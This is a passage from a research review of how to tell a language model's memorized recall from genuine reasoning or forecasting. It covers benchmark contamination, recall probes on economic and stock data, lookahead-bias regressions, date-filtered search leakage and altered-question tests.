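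Documents that contain both names help a model learn the link between them, but other documents about either one matter too. The model may also have seen the fact in earlier training text or combined information from several documents. However, removing every mention of either name meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, while removing only the documents with both names meant replacing less than 5%, so the two edits differ greatly in how much text they change as well as in which facts they remove.

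The researchers also used three multiple-choice tests: MMLU and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. They used a keyword search to find up to 1,000 relevant documents for each question. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Test | Just-learned questions, same text | Just-learned questions, documents removed | Not-yet-learned questions, same text | Not-yet-learned questions, documents added |
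|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The columns labeled "same text" show the results of repeating the training without any edits. The researchers had chosen just-learned questions that the original model answered correctly and not-yet-learned questions that it answered incorrectly. Repeating the same training reproduced only 78% to 85% of the correct answers, which the researchers attribute to small differences in how the computation runs across many processors. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about whether one document taught a model one fact. The researchers ran each version three times and compared the edited runs with the unedited repeats, which keeps them from mistaking this variation for an effect of the edits.

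The edits clearly changed what the models learned, but the experiments do not fully separate recall from background knowledge. Many of the documents the search found did not contain enough information to answer the question, so some of the gain may have come from training on more text about the subject. The experiments also covered only an early stage of pretraining, so they do not show how much of the effect would last until the end.

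### Copies of a mathematics test

Researchers can control exactly how often a model sees a test by planting copies of it in the training text. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into ordinary web text. They then trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on the result.

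The researchers measured loss, which falls as a model gives the correct solution a higher probability, and the share of problems the model answered correctly. Up to ten copies of the test made little difference to either measure. Performance improved sharply at around 100 copies, and accuracy came close to 100% with the most copies. A model with a normal score may therefore have seen several copies of the test.

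To estimate how much a copy was worth, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this formula separately for each number of copies from 0 to 316:

- loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *A* and *α* describe how loss falls as computation increases. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The estimate of *E* fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594, which suggests that one copy lowered loss more than any amount of extra training on the clean text could. But if models trained on clean text are already close to this limit, even a small reduction in loss can take them below it.

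That conclusion relies on extrapolating a three-parameter curve fitted to only five small model sizes. The limit is also specific to that collection of web text, and a clean collection with more mathematics would probably have a lower one.

The researchers next reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Either change reduced the largest model's accuracy to 0.04% or less, however many copies it had seen. But in Chai and colleagues' experiments, a version of Mistral kept almost all the benefit of leaked questions after rewording. Mistral was a far more capable model, and on MMLU it only had to choose an option instead of writing a full solution. A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore good evidence of word-for-word recall, but a small drop does not rule out recall.

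Adding randomness also helped reveal which answers were memorized. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Raising it to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, but only about 2 for those trained on ten or fewer. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, since a single wrong token can take the model off the memorized text. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that randomness would harm real reasoning less. This is plausible, but their models could solve hardly any problems they hadn't seen, so there was no successful reasoning to compare.

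Further training on fresh text raised the loss of heavily contaminated models, presumably because it diluted the copies. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. The researchers think the heavily contaminated models forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

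### State-controlled media in 37 countries

Governments can get many news outlets to publish the same text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether this affects what models write. They measured how favorable a model's answers were to a government, not whether the answers were correct, so the study does not estimate a salience slope. But it shows how researchers can combine several kinds of evidence when they cannot retrain a commercial model.

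The researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They asked four commercial models the same political questions in that language and in English, and used a language model to judge which answer was more favorable to the country. In countries with less press freedom, the answer in the national language was more likely to be the more favorable one.

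Governments do not control the press at random, so this comparison is not a natural experiment. For example, people in countries with little press freedom may write more favorably about their governments even outside the news. Comparing each answer with an English one controls for how models describe a country in any language, but not for what people write in the national language. The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages and found that the pattern was specific to questions about the country itself.

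They then looked for a mechanism in China. In a public collection of about 189 million Chinese web documents, 1.64% shared long sequences of words with articles that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

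The training text of commercial models is secret, so the researchers tested whether the models could complete phrases from these articles. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases, and the models produced a close match for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models' training text probably included state-coordinated text.

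To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese training text, on three kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other articles from state-controlled media and general web pages also made its answers more favorable, but by less. The larger effect of the scripted articles is therefore the best evidence that their content mattered.

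The added documents were the last Chinese text that Llama 2 saw in pretraining, and recent text tends to influence a model more. The experiment therefore shows that state-coordinated media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much such media has changed the answers of commercial models. Each part of the study has a different weakness, but state influence on training text explains all the results better than any single alternative. A study of recall could combine evidence in the same way, by comparing accuracy across events, searching public training text for the outcomes and adding some of those outcomes to an open model's training text.

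### What small models can show about the largest ones

Most of these experiments use small models because retraining a leading model would cost far too much. Lesci and colleagues offer some support for this approach: they found that the pattern of memorization in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the one with 12 billion, although the two smallest models predicted it less reliably. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is about 130 times the size of the largest Pythia model and more than 4,000 times the size of any model in the MATH experiment.

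Small models are more useful for showing that exposure causes recall than for estimating how much exposure a leading model needs. Larger models generally memorize more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of around 100 copies is probably too high for them. But leading models also train on far more text, which dilutes each copy. In the MATH experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The same share of 10 trillion tokens would be about 145,000 copies. Applying either the number of copies or their share of the text to a leading model would require further evidence.

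Small models also reason too little to show how recall and reasoning interact. A leading model might learn a general method from a published solution that a small model could only memorize. It might also solve the problem without having seen the solution, in which case exposure would not change its score. Planted documents are also usually exact copies, whereas journalists describe the same event in many ways, which may make the facts easier to recall when answering a new question.

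Competing news avoids these problems because it can vary the exposure of the leading models themselves. Researchers would need only the dates of events, a measure of coverage and the models' answers. They could use experiments on open models to learn how recall changes with exposure, then test whether a leading model's accuracy differs between events from quiet news days and events from busy ones.

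## Asking the model directly what it remembers

Researchers can also test a model's memory without measuring coverage. A recall probe is a prompt that gives no evidence for an answer, so that a correct reply should come from memory. For a mayoral election, the researcher would leave out the poll and ask who won. But a model could guess the winner from how the town usually votes, so one correct answer would be weak evidence of recall. Financial data suit recall probes better because general knowledge doesn't reveal a stock's closing price on a particular day, and a guess about whether the stock rose or fell that day would be right only about half the time.

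Economists also have a practical reason to use recall probes. Many test language models by showing them old news and asking what the market did next. If a model learned the outcomes in training, such a test overstates its skill, a problem known as lookahead bias.

### Which numbers models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures from 1990 onward, giving it only each figure's name and date. They also showed it the front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, about nine at a time, and asked for the date. The model's training cutoff was October 2023.

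| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the S&P 500 stock index's daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Days with the right direction for the index | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Average error in the unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Right month and year for the headlines | 90.4% | 20.7% |
| Right exact date for the headlines | 47.0% | 7.9% |

A model that knows some history can date a headline about a war or an election without remembering the headline, so the headline test doesn't measure recall alone. Getting the exact day right is better evidence of memory. The test also can't show whether the model remembers front-page stories better than others, because all the headlines came from the front page.

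Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that GPT-4o also recalled the month-end prices of individual stocks, and did so better for prominent companies and recent years. Prominence doesn't explain all of the variation, because even among seven giant technology companies, the average error ranged from 0.4% for Meta to 36% for Apple. The researchers suggest that the training text may contain relatively little about older prices, and the prices tested went back to 1990 for Apple but only to 2012 for Meta. Stock splits may also contribute, because data providers usually restate a company's old prices after a split, so the training text can contain two prices for the same date. Apple has split its stock several times since 1990, while Meta never has. GPT-4o mostly underestimated Apple's prices, which fits this explanation because the restated prices are lower than the originals.

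Crane, Karra and Soto's Federal Reserve discussion paper *Total Recall* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet also remembered some statistics better than others. The researchers asked the model for each quarterly figure ten times and averaged its answers. It recalled American unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War. For growth in GDP and industrial production, its answers followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quicker swings.

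Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP and later revise it. Claude's answers mixed the first and revised figures whichever one the researchers asked for, even though journalists cover GDP heavily, so the amount of coverage can't be the only thing that matters. Repetition probably helps a model remember a number most when the documents agree on it. But Crane and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be partly specific to this model or prompt. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's GDP figures were off by an average of only 0.15 points.

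In *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025) asked models for past stock returns without any context and used the answers to estimate lookahead bias. The bias was negligible for smaller models and for finer-grained data. We would expect the second result if coverage drives recall, because newspapers report the whole market's performance over a month far more often than one company's performance on one day.

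### Why remembered outcomes hide a model's skill

Telling a model to ignore what it knows made no visible difference in one test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth had exceeded 2.5% in various quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were just six of them. Crane and colleagues found that, when asked about a typical day in the past, Claude was likely to treat at least one major statistic as already released when it had not been.

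Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and argue that forecasts of outcomes a model has already seen cannot reveal its skill. A correct answer could be a good forecast or a recalled result, and a wrong one could be a forecasting error or an imitation of a forecaster of the time by a model that has memorized the result. Every answer is therefore compatible with any forecast the model would have made without having seen the outcome. Economists say that the model's skill is not identified, meaning that the data cannot determine it without further assumptions. Training a model to forget the outcomes doesn't solve this, because the training may only keep them out of its answers.

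They also argue that recall probes give only a lower bound on memory, because a probe can fail when the researcher uses the wrong prompt, even if the model remembers the answer. GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's monthly price change right 73% of the time without context and 84% when the prompt included the previous two months' prices. For months after the cutoff, its accuracy stayed at about 56% even with those prices, so they seem to have helped it retrieve what it had stored.

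The objection is correct about skill, and comparing salience slopes before and after the cutoff has the same limitation. Researchers can still detect recall, and they can estimate its average effect if they can defend an extra assumption, such as that coverage varied almost at random because of competing news.

### Probing for one company on one day

On July 28, 2020, Kodak's stock more than tripled on news of a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. The next day the stock closed up another 318%. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses this case to explain its method, which compares a model's answers to two prompts. The June 2026 version applies the method to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a training cutoff of December 2023.

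The forecast prompt gives the model a headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients," to classify as good, bad or neutral for the stock price. The model answered "good" with full confidence. It could have reasoned that a large government loan helps a company, or remembered the next day's surge.

The recall probe leaves out the news. It gives the company's name and the next trading day, and asks whether the stock closed up or down. The model must answer "up", "down" or, if it doesn't recall, "unknown". The researchers use the probability that the model assigns to each word:

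- recall strength = P(up) + P(down)
- recalled direction = P(up) − P(down)

For Kodak, P(up) was about 0.9999, so both measures were close to 1. But a model that gives "up" a probability of 0.5, "down" 0.4 and "unknown" 0.1 has a recall strength of 0.9 and a recalled direction of only 0.1.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the probe detects real memories by testing if the recalled direction matched the next day's return for 91,357 headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023. In the half of cases with stronger recall, the return was 0.306 percentage points higher for each one-unit increase in recalled direction. The other half showed no clear relationship.

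The probe therefore picks up some memory, but not much. If the model always gave the right direction, that figure would be about as large as the average price move, which was probably around 2%, judging by the published spread of returns. The actual figure of 0.306 implies that the model was right only about 58% of the time, yet recall strength in this half averaged 0.79. Recall strength seems to measure how readily the model answers more than how accurately it remembers. The weak memory is also consistent with Didisheim and colleagues' finding that lookahead bias is small for fine-grained data.

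### Do forecasts improve when recall is stronger?

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao and colleagues therefore test whether forecasts predict returns better when recall is stronger:

- next-day return = *a* + *bF* + *cL* + *d*(*F* × *L*)

*F* is the forecast, which is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. *L* is recall strength. The regression also adjusts for each company's average return and for the average return on each date. The coefficient *b* is the effect of the forecast when recall strength is 0. The coefficient *d* is the extra effect when recall strength is 1, and a positive *d* suggests contamination.

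The researchers ran the same test on 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020, in which managers discuss results with investors. The model read the start of each transcript and predicted, on a five-step scale from −1 to 1, whether the company would increase its capital spending. The outcome was capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of the company's assets.

| | Headlines | Earnings calls |
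|---|---|---|
| Average recall strength | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Effect of the forecast, ignoring recall | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Effect when recall strength is 0 (*b*) | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Extra effect when recall strength is 1 (*d*) | 0.162 | 0.512 |
| *d* divided by its standard error | 3.6 | 2.0 |

When the model read a headline as good rather than neutral, the next day's return was 0.141 points higher on average if recall strength was 0, and 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points higher if it was 1. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The result for earnings calls is weaker. It is barely significant by the usual test, and it depends on a small number of cases, because recall strength was below 0.02 in at least 90% of all cases.

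To check whether recall strength just reflects the model's confidence in its forecast, the researchers controlled for the probability the model gave to the forecast it chose. More confident forecasts predicted outcomes better, but *d* hardly changed for either headlines or earnings calls.

### Perfect recall can escape the test

The mathematics behind the test shows why it can detect contamination but not measure it. Gao and colleagues divide each outcome into a part that the news makes predictable, *m*, and a surprise, *e*. A contaminated forecast contains some of the surprise:

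- outcome = *m* + *e*
- forecast = *m* + *gLe*

Here *g* is the model's use of its memory, from 0 for none to 1 for full use. Let *v* be the variance of *m*, which is the honest forecast, and *s* the variance of the surprise. The slope of the outcome on the forecast is their covariance divided by the variance of the forecast. Since *m* and *e* are unrelated, this is:

- slope = (*v* + *gLs*) / (*v* + *g*²*L*²*s*)

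A forecast made without any memory of the outcome has a slope of 1. A small amount of memory makes the slope steeper, because the forecast moves only slightly toward the surprise while the outcome moves by the full amount. When the model remembers everything and uses it, the forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 1 again.

Stock returns are mostly surprise, so let *v* be 1 and *s* be 99. If the model makes full use of its memory (*g* = 1), the slopes are:

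| Recall strength | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1.97 | 5.48 | 1.96 | 1.11 | 1 |

A slope of about 2 could therefore mean that the forecast contains 1% of the surprise or half of it.

*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026), presented at a May 2026 conference, points out that the worst contamination can go undetected. If a model remembers half the outcomes perfectly and the other half not at all, the slope is 1 in both groups, so *d* is zero even though half the forecasts are pure recall.

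The June version of the paper excludes this case by assuming that *g* is less than 1 and that the slope doesn't fall as recall strength rises. But a *g* of 0.9 barely helps, since the slope at full recall strength would still be only 1.11. In this example the slope peaks when *gL* is about 0.09, so it keeps rising up to a recall strength of 1 only if *g* is at most about 0.09, which means the model makes very little use of its memory.

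This matters for the headlines because strong recall was common. Recall strength was at least 0.999 for a tenth of them, and averaged 0.04 in the weaker half and 0.79 in the stronger half. With full use of memory, the slopes at those two averages would be about 4.3 and 1.3, so the test would give a negative *d* for a badly contaminated model. Real forecasts are limited to good, neutral or bad, which is cruder than the formula assumes, but a *d* of zero or below does not prove that a model is reasoning.

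### Large price moves and famous companies

A positive *d* can also appear without contamination. Suppose a model reads headlines correctly 55% of the time on every day and never uses its memory. On calm days prices move by 1%, and on turbulent days by 4%. The average return after a "good" forecast is then:

- calm days: 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.1%
- turbulent days: 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4 = 0.4%

The forecast looks four times as powerful on turbulent days only because prices moved more. Journalists also write more about those days, so the model will tend to remember them better. The regression would therefore give a positive *d* even though none of the forecasts relied on recall.

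The proof in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) assumes that surprises are equally large whatever the recall strength, which is probably false. According to slides for a talk on the paper, the yearly average recall strength ranged from 0.31 to 0.61 between 2012 and 2019 and reached 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused some of the largest market moves in decades.

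The paper does not control for the size of price moves or the amount of coverage. Its adjustments for company and date remove differences in average returns, but the forecast can still have a larger effect on turbulent days or for volatile companies.

An earlier version of the paper gives another reason for concern. It measured recall by how familiar the least predictable words in the prompt were to the model. The extra predictive power at high familiarity came from the smallest fifth of companies, and the effect was negative for the others. Small companies usually get less coverage, so recall would more naturally produce a stronger effect among larger companies. Small companies' stock prices also tend to move more, which fits the explanation based on price moves.

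He recommends comparing cases with similar company size, news volume and past volatility. He also suggests probing for the wrong date or the wrong company. If the model is using a specific memory, only the right combination of company and date should show the effect. The June version reports none of these checks.

He also raises the problem that the recall probe and the forecast prompt are different questions. A model may recall the price move when asked directly but not use it when reading the headline, or the headline may trigger a memory that the date alone did not. For direct evidence, researchers can check whether hiding the company's name moves the forecast away from the recalled direction.

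### Why the check after the cutoff is weak

Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff. The interaction between the forecast and recall strength was no longer statistically significant, and they conclude that memory had caused the interaction in the original test.

However, recall strength in 2024 averaged about seven in a million. With almost no variation in recall strength, the regression cannot show whether forecasts work better when it is higher. The estimate of *d* was about 10,000, which makes sense only if we multiply it by a typical difference in recall strength. The table does this, showing how much a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strength added to the effect of the forecast:

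| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | 95% interval after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.067 | 0.058 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
| Earnings calls | 0.065 | 0.091 | −0.04 to 0.22 |

These figures are calculated from the paper's published results. On this scale, the estimates after the cutoff are about as large as those before it, but they are too imprecise to show whether the effect disappeared or stayed the same.

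The recall probe also picked up something other than memory in the later earnings calls. The recalled direction still predicted capital spending after the cutoff, with an estimate about three times its standard error, even though the model could not have remembered those outcomes. The tiny differences in probability may reflect lasting differences between companies, because there were too few quarters to adjust for each company and the researchers adjusted for industry instead.

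Forecasts also worked better after the cutoff. A one-step change in the headline forecast had an effect of 0.436 points in 2024, compared with 0.209 for the whole earlier period and 0.303 at full recall strength. The model could not have remembered the 2024 returns, so this is good evidence that it can extract useful information from headlines. It also shows that the effect of a forecast can change a lot for reasons unrelated to memory.

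Recall strength had fallen to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023, well before the stated cutoff. The training text may have contained little about recent stock prices, or the model may have learned to answer "unknown" when asked about recent dates. In the second case, low recall strength would partly reflect caution.

Media salience would be a better check because it varies as much after the cutoff as before it. A researcher could replace recall strength with the number of articles published about each company on the day after the headline. Any advantage on heavily covered days should shrink in 2024 if it comes from recall, but continue if it comes from larger price moves.

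### Market returns that models know and do not know

*NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) used recall probes on more recent models, asking for monthly values from the Fama–French data library, a public source that many economists use. Its series include the market return, which is the return of the whole American stock market minus the return on Treasury bills. They also include a size series, which compares small companies with large ones, and a momentum series, which compares stocks that have recently done well with those that have done badly. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and the true values, and the share of answers for the market return that were within 0.25 percentage points of the true value.

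| | Market return | Within 0.25 points | Size | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% | −0.02 | −0.13 |

All three series come from the same library and cover the same period. If the models had learned them only from copies of the library, they should recall all three about equally well. But news outlets constantly report how the whole market did, while the size and momentum series appear mostly in specialist sources. This is probably why the models recall the market return so much better. *NumLeak* doesn't measure coverage, so it can't show how quickly recall rises with coverage.

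A confident answer is evidence of memory only if it matches the true value. Kotawala also asked about five invented series, such as the "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor". Three Anthropic models declined all 180 questions, while five models from other companies gave a number for 295 of 300. A researcher who counted any answer as a memory would therefore be measuring how each company trained its models to handle uncertainty.

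The results also depend on how the question is worded. In the main test, Sonnet's answers for the market return had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual figures, but it was right only 52.5% of the time when asked which of two months had the higher return. Telling it to think step by step lowered the correlation to 0.78. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helped models recall simple facts, so thinking doesn't affect all kinds of recall in the same way.

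### Numbers planted in a small model

Kotawala then gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, extra training on text about an invented series of 480 monthly values. Each value appeared in the text 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, and the model went through the text eight times. He tested its memory by checking whether it gave the true value a higher probability than any of several alternatives. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

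| Mentions of each value | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value ranked first | 10% | 13% | 67% | 93% |

After 20 mentions, the model also wrote the exact value for all 30 months tested. After five mentions, its written answers barely correlated with the true values, even though it usually ranked the true value first. In the best of four training runs, it ranked the true value first for 29 of the 30 months but wrote it for only five months. When the true value did not rank first, an adjacent month's value usually did, so the model had often stored the numbers but linked them to the wrong months.

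This supports Lopez-Lira and colleagues' view that a failed probe doesn't prove a lack of memory. Researchers who can see only a model's written answers may therefore underestimate how much it has stored. A large model could need a very different number of mentions, because this experiment used a small model and concentrated extra training instead of ordinary pretraining.

### Removing recall from a sentiment score

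Recall can also affect answers to questions that don't ask for a return. Kotawala asked models to rate investors' mood toward American stocks in a given month from −1 to 1, with no information except the month. Across 77 months, Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the market's actual returns. He then used a regression to remove the part of each rating that could be predicted from the return Sonnet recalled for that month, and the correlation fell to 0.02. For Opus, which was tested on 40 months, it fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

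Kotawala concludes that recalled returns explain 99.9% of the relationship. But Sonnet's recalled returns are almost identical to the actual ones, so removing them removes nearly everything that tracks the market, whatever its source. Suppose a survey of investors from the time had a correlation of *a* with actual returns, and the model's recalled returns had a correlation of *r* with them. If the errors in the two were unrelated, removing recall would leave the survey with a correlation of:

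- *a*(1 − *r*²) / √(1 − *a*²*r*²)

With *a* = 0.74 and *r* = 0.98, this is only 0.04. The same method would attribute almost all of the survey's accuracy to the model's memory, even though the model had no part in the survey.

Another of Kotawala's tests suggests that the ratings don't depend only on recalled returns. For 30 months between 1926 and 1965, the correlation between Sonnet's recalled returns and the actual returns was only 0.31. A one-point rise in the actual return still went with a rise of 0.061 in Sonnet's rating, compared with 0.066 in the later period. A one-point rise in the recalled return went with a rise of 0.012, compared with 0.064 in the later period. Kotawala suggests that the model was using its knowledge of events such as the Great Depression. This is also recall, since the prompt gave only a date, but of the period's history rather than the month's return.

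Other researchers also use a model's memory as a benchmark. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds an investment portfolio from what a model remembers of currency returns, then uses that portfolio to control for lookahead bias in the model's forecasts. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) contrasts a model's answers with and without financial context, so that the model's memory of price moves doesn't influence its trading decisions.

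Subtracting memory in this way is more informative when the model's memory is poor. If recalled returns had a correlation of only 0.57 with actual returns, as Haiku's did, the survey's correlation would fall from 0.74 to 0.55 rather than to 0.04. A much larger fall than that in a model's own ratings would be evidence that they depended on recalled returns. For a model that remembers the market almost perfectly, the method cannot separate recall from a genuine signal.

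## How the method compares with new, altered and anonymized questions

Comparing well-covered events with obscure ones is one of several ways to tell recall from reasoning. Researchers can also ask about events after the training cutoff, alter old questions so that memorized answers are wrong, hide names and dates, or instruct the model to ignore what it knows.

| Method | What it removes | Main cost | How it can fail |
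|---|---|---|---|
| Compare heavy and light coverage | Nothing | Counting coverage, and many questions | Famous events differ in other ways, or the model recalls both groups equally |
| Ask about new events | Stored outcomes | Waiting for events to happen | Too few questions, or a search tool that finds the outcome |
| Alter the question | The benefit of a stored answer | Careful editing by hand | The new version is harder or less familiar |
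| Hide names and dates | The cues that bring an outcome to mind | Editing, and testing the disguise | The model guesses the identity or loses useful information |
| Tell the model to ignore what it knows | Part of the benefit of memory | Almost nothing | The model still uses the outcome |

The coverage comparison shows only a difference in recall, but it leaves the original questions unchanged, so researchers can apply it to existing test results.

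### Questions about events after the cutoff

New questions are the most direct way to measure how well a model predicts, but for models with cutoffs in mid-2026 they cover only a few months. A question about July also stops being new as soon as a developer trains a model on text from August.

Programming tests have the same problem. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, an October 2026 review of code generation, the contest problems in LiveCodeBench end in April 2025. The last public set of its successor, LiveCodeBench Pro, covers July to September 2025. Researchers who want new problems for a 2026 model have to collect them from later contests.

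The review did this, and one of its findings changed on the new problems. On HumanEval+, an older test that models have probably seen, asking a model to fix the faults reported by code-checking software lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points. On problems from contests held after the models' training cutoffs, none of the ten techniques tested had a clear effect on correctness. The models may have started from memorized solutions to HumanEval+ and made them worse. But the best models also scored so high on that test that they had little room to improve.

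Researchers can still reuse old questions with models trained before the outcomes were known. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checks each question against each model's stated cutoff and excludes the question if the model could have learned the outcome.

A test that uses only questions with known answers can give some of those answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody can settle this as "no" until 2036, so if it appears in a set of settled questions, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had settled early like this. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed.

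### Search tools that reveal the outcome

Many forecasting systems let the model search the web. For past events, researchers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question opened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's date filter keeps out later information. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, retrieved about 100 pages for each and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

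Only 457 of the 38,879 pages gave the answer outright, but 41% of the questions had at least one such page, and 71% had at least one page with a strong clue. These figures are approximate because the model's ratings matched those of human readers on 76% of the pages the readers checked.

Pages reveal outcomes in several ways. One database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An article from 2016 appeared beside a link to news from December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. A page can also reveal an outcome by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war.

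El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score:

- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over all questions.

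The model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events from after its training cutoff. It scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with clean ones (lower is better), so the clean pages hardly helped. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer, it scored 0.108. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose only questions for which the search had found the answer.

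Having another model screen the pages reduces leaks of later information but doesn't eliminate them. In Ma and colleagues' audit, 1.37% of search results revealed later information even after screening. Their system allows up to 20 results per question, so if leaks were independent, a question with 20 results would have a 24% chance of at least one. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a second model flagged leaks after screening for 14 of 76 questions that involved web searches. A single leak can change a forecast greatly. *LEAF* (2026) describes a forecast, made as of June 2025, about which leader would be the first to depart. An article from September raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's probability from 0% to 92%.

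Screening pages also can't correct the order in which a search engine lists them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently features the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

Leaks would also distort a comparison based on coverage. Famous events attract more follow-up articles, so searches about them probably reveal the outcome more often. Accuracy would then rise with coverage even for events after the cutoff. The safest approach is to turn off search and give the model a fixed set of documents saved before the event.

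### Questions with altered answers

Researchers can alter a question so that the same steps lead to a different answer. A model that works through the steps should reach the new answer, while one that relies on recall of the original question may give the old one.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program. It pairs each with 12 questions and ten fictitious versions, which replace the names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the stated total. Nine models then answered the questions, given either the real or a fictitious text. The averages in this table are calculated from the published results.

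| Type of question | Average change with fictitious text | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Needs reasoning, and the answer changes | −7.2 points | −8.1 to −6.5 |
| Answer is stated in the text, and it changes | −5.5 points | −9.3 to −1.9 |
| Needs reasoning, but the answer stays the same | −2.1 points | −6.0 to +1.5 |

When the models got these reasoning questions wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, even though the first row looks like evidence of recall. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the models rarely skip the reasoning and repeat a stored answer.

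This doesn't rule out recall on the real texts. A model may have memorized how many people have walked on the Moon, but a passage about an invented program and its astronauts may not trigger recall of that number. Accuracy could then fall without the model giving the old answer.

The drop could also have causes unrelated to stored answers. Accuracy fell even when the model only had to find the answer in the text, so unfamiliar names may make a text harder to follow. Replacing a round number with an awkward one makes arithmetic harder. The editing can also introduce errors. People had to correct almost half of the questions and answers drafted by an AI model, and the process took about 200 hours.

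Another problem is that mixing real and invented details lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose to 50%, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. Models seem to make more errors reading false statements about people familiar from their training data than reading statements about unfamiliar people.

Counting answers that match the original question reveals more when the rest of the question stays recognizable. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* describes a test that changed one number in school maths problems. Three models had already solved the original problems without written working. Given ten attempts at the changed problems in English, they produced the original answer for 27% to 32% of the problems without working, and for 16% to 25% with working. These figures overstate recall, because about 10% of the changes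 left the correct answer the same.

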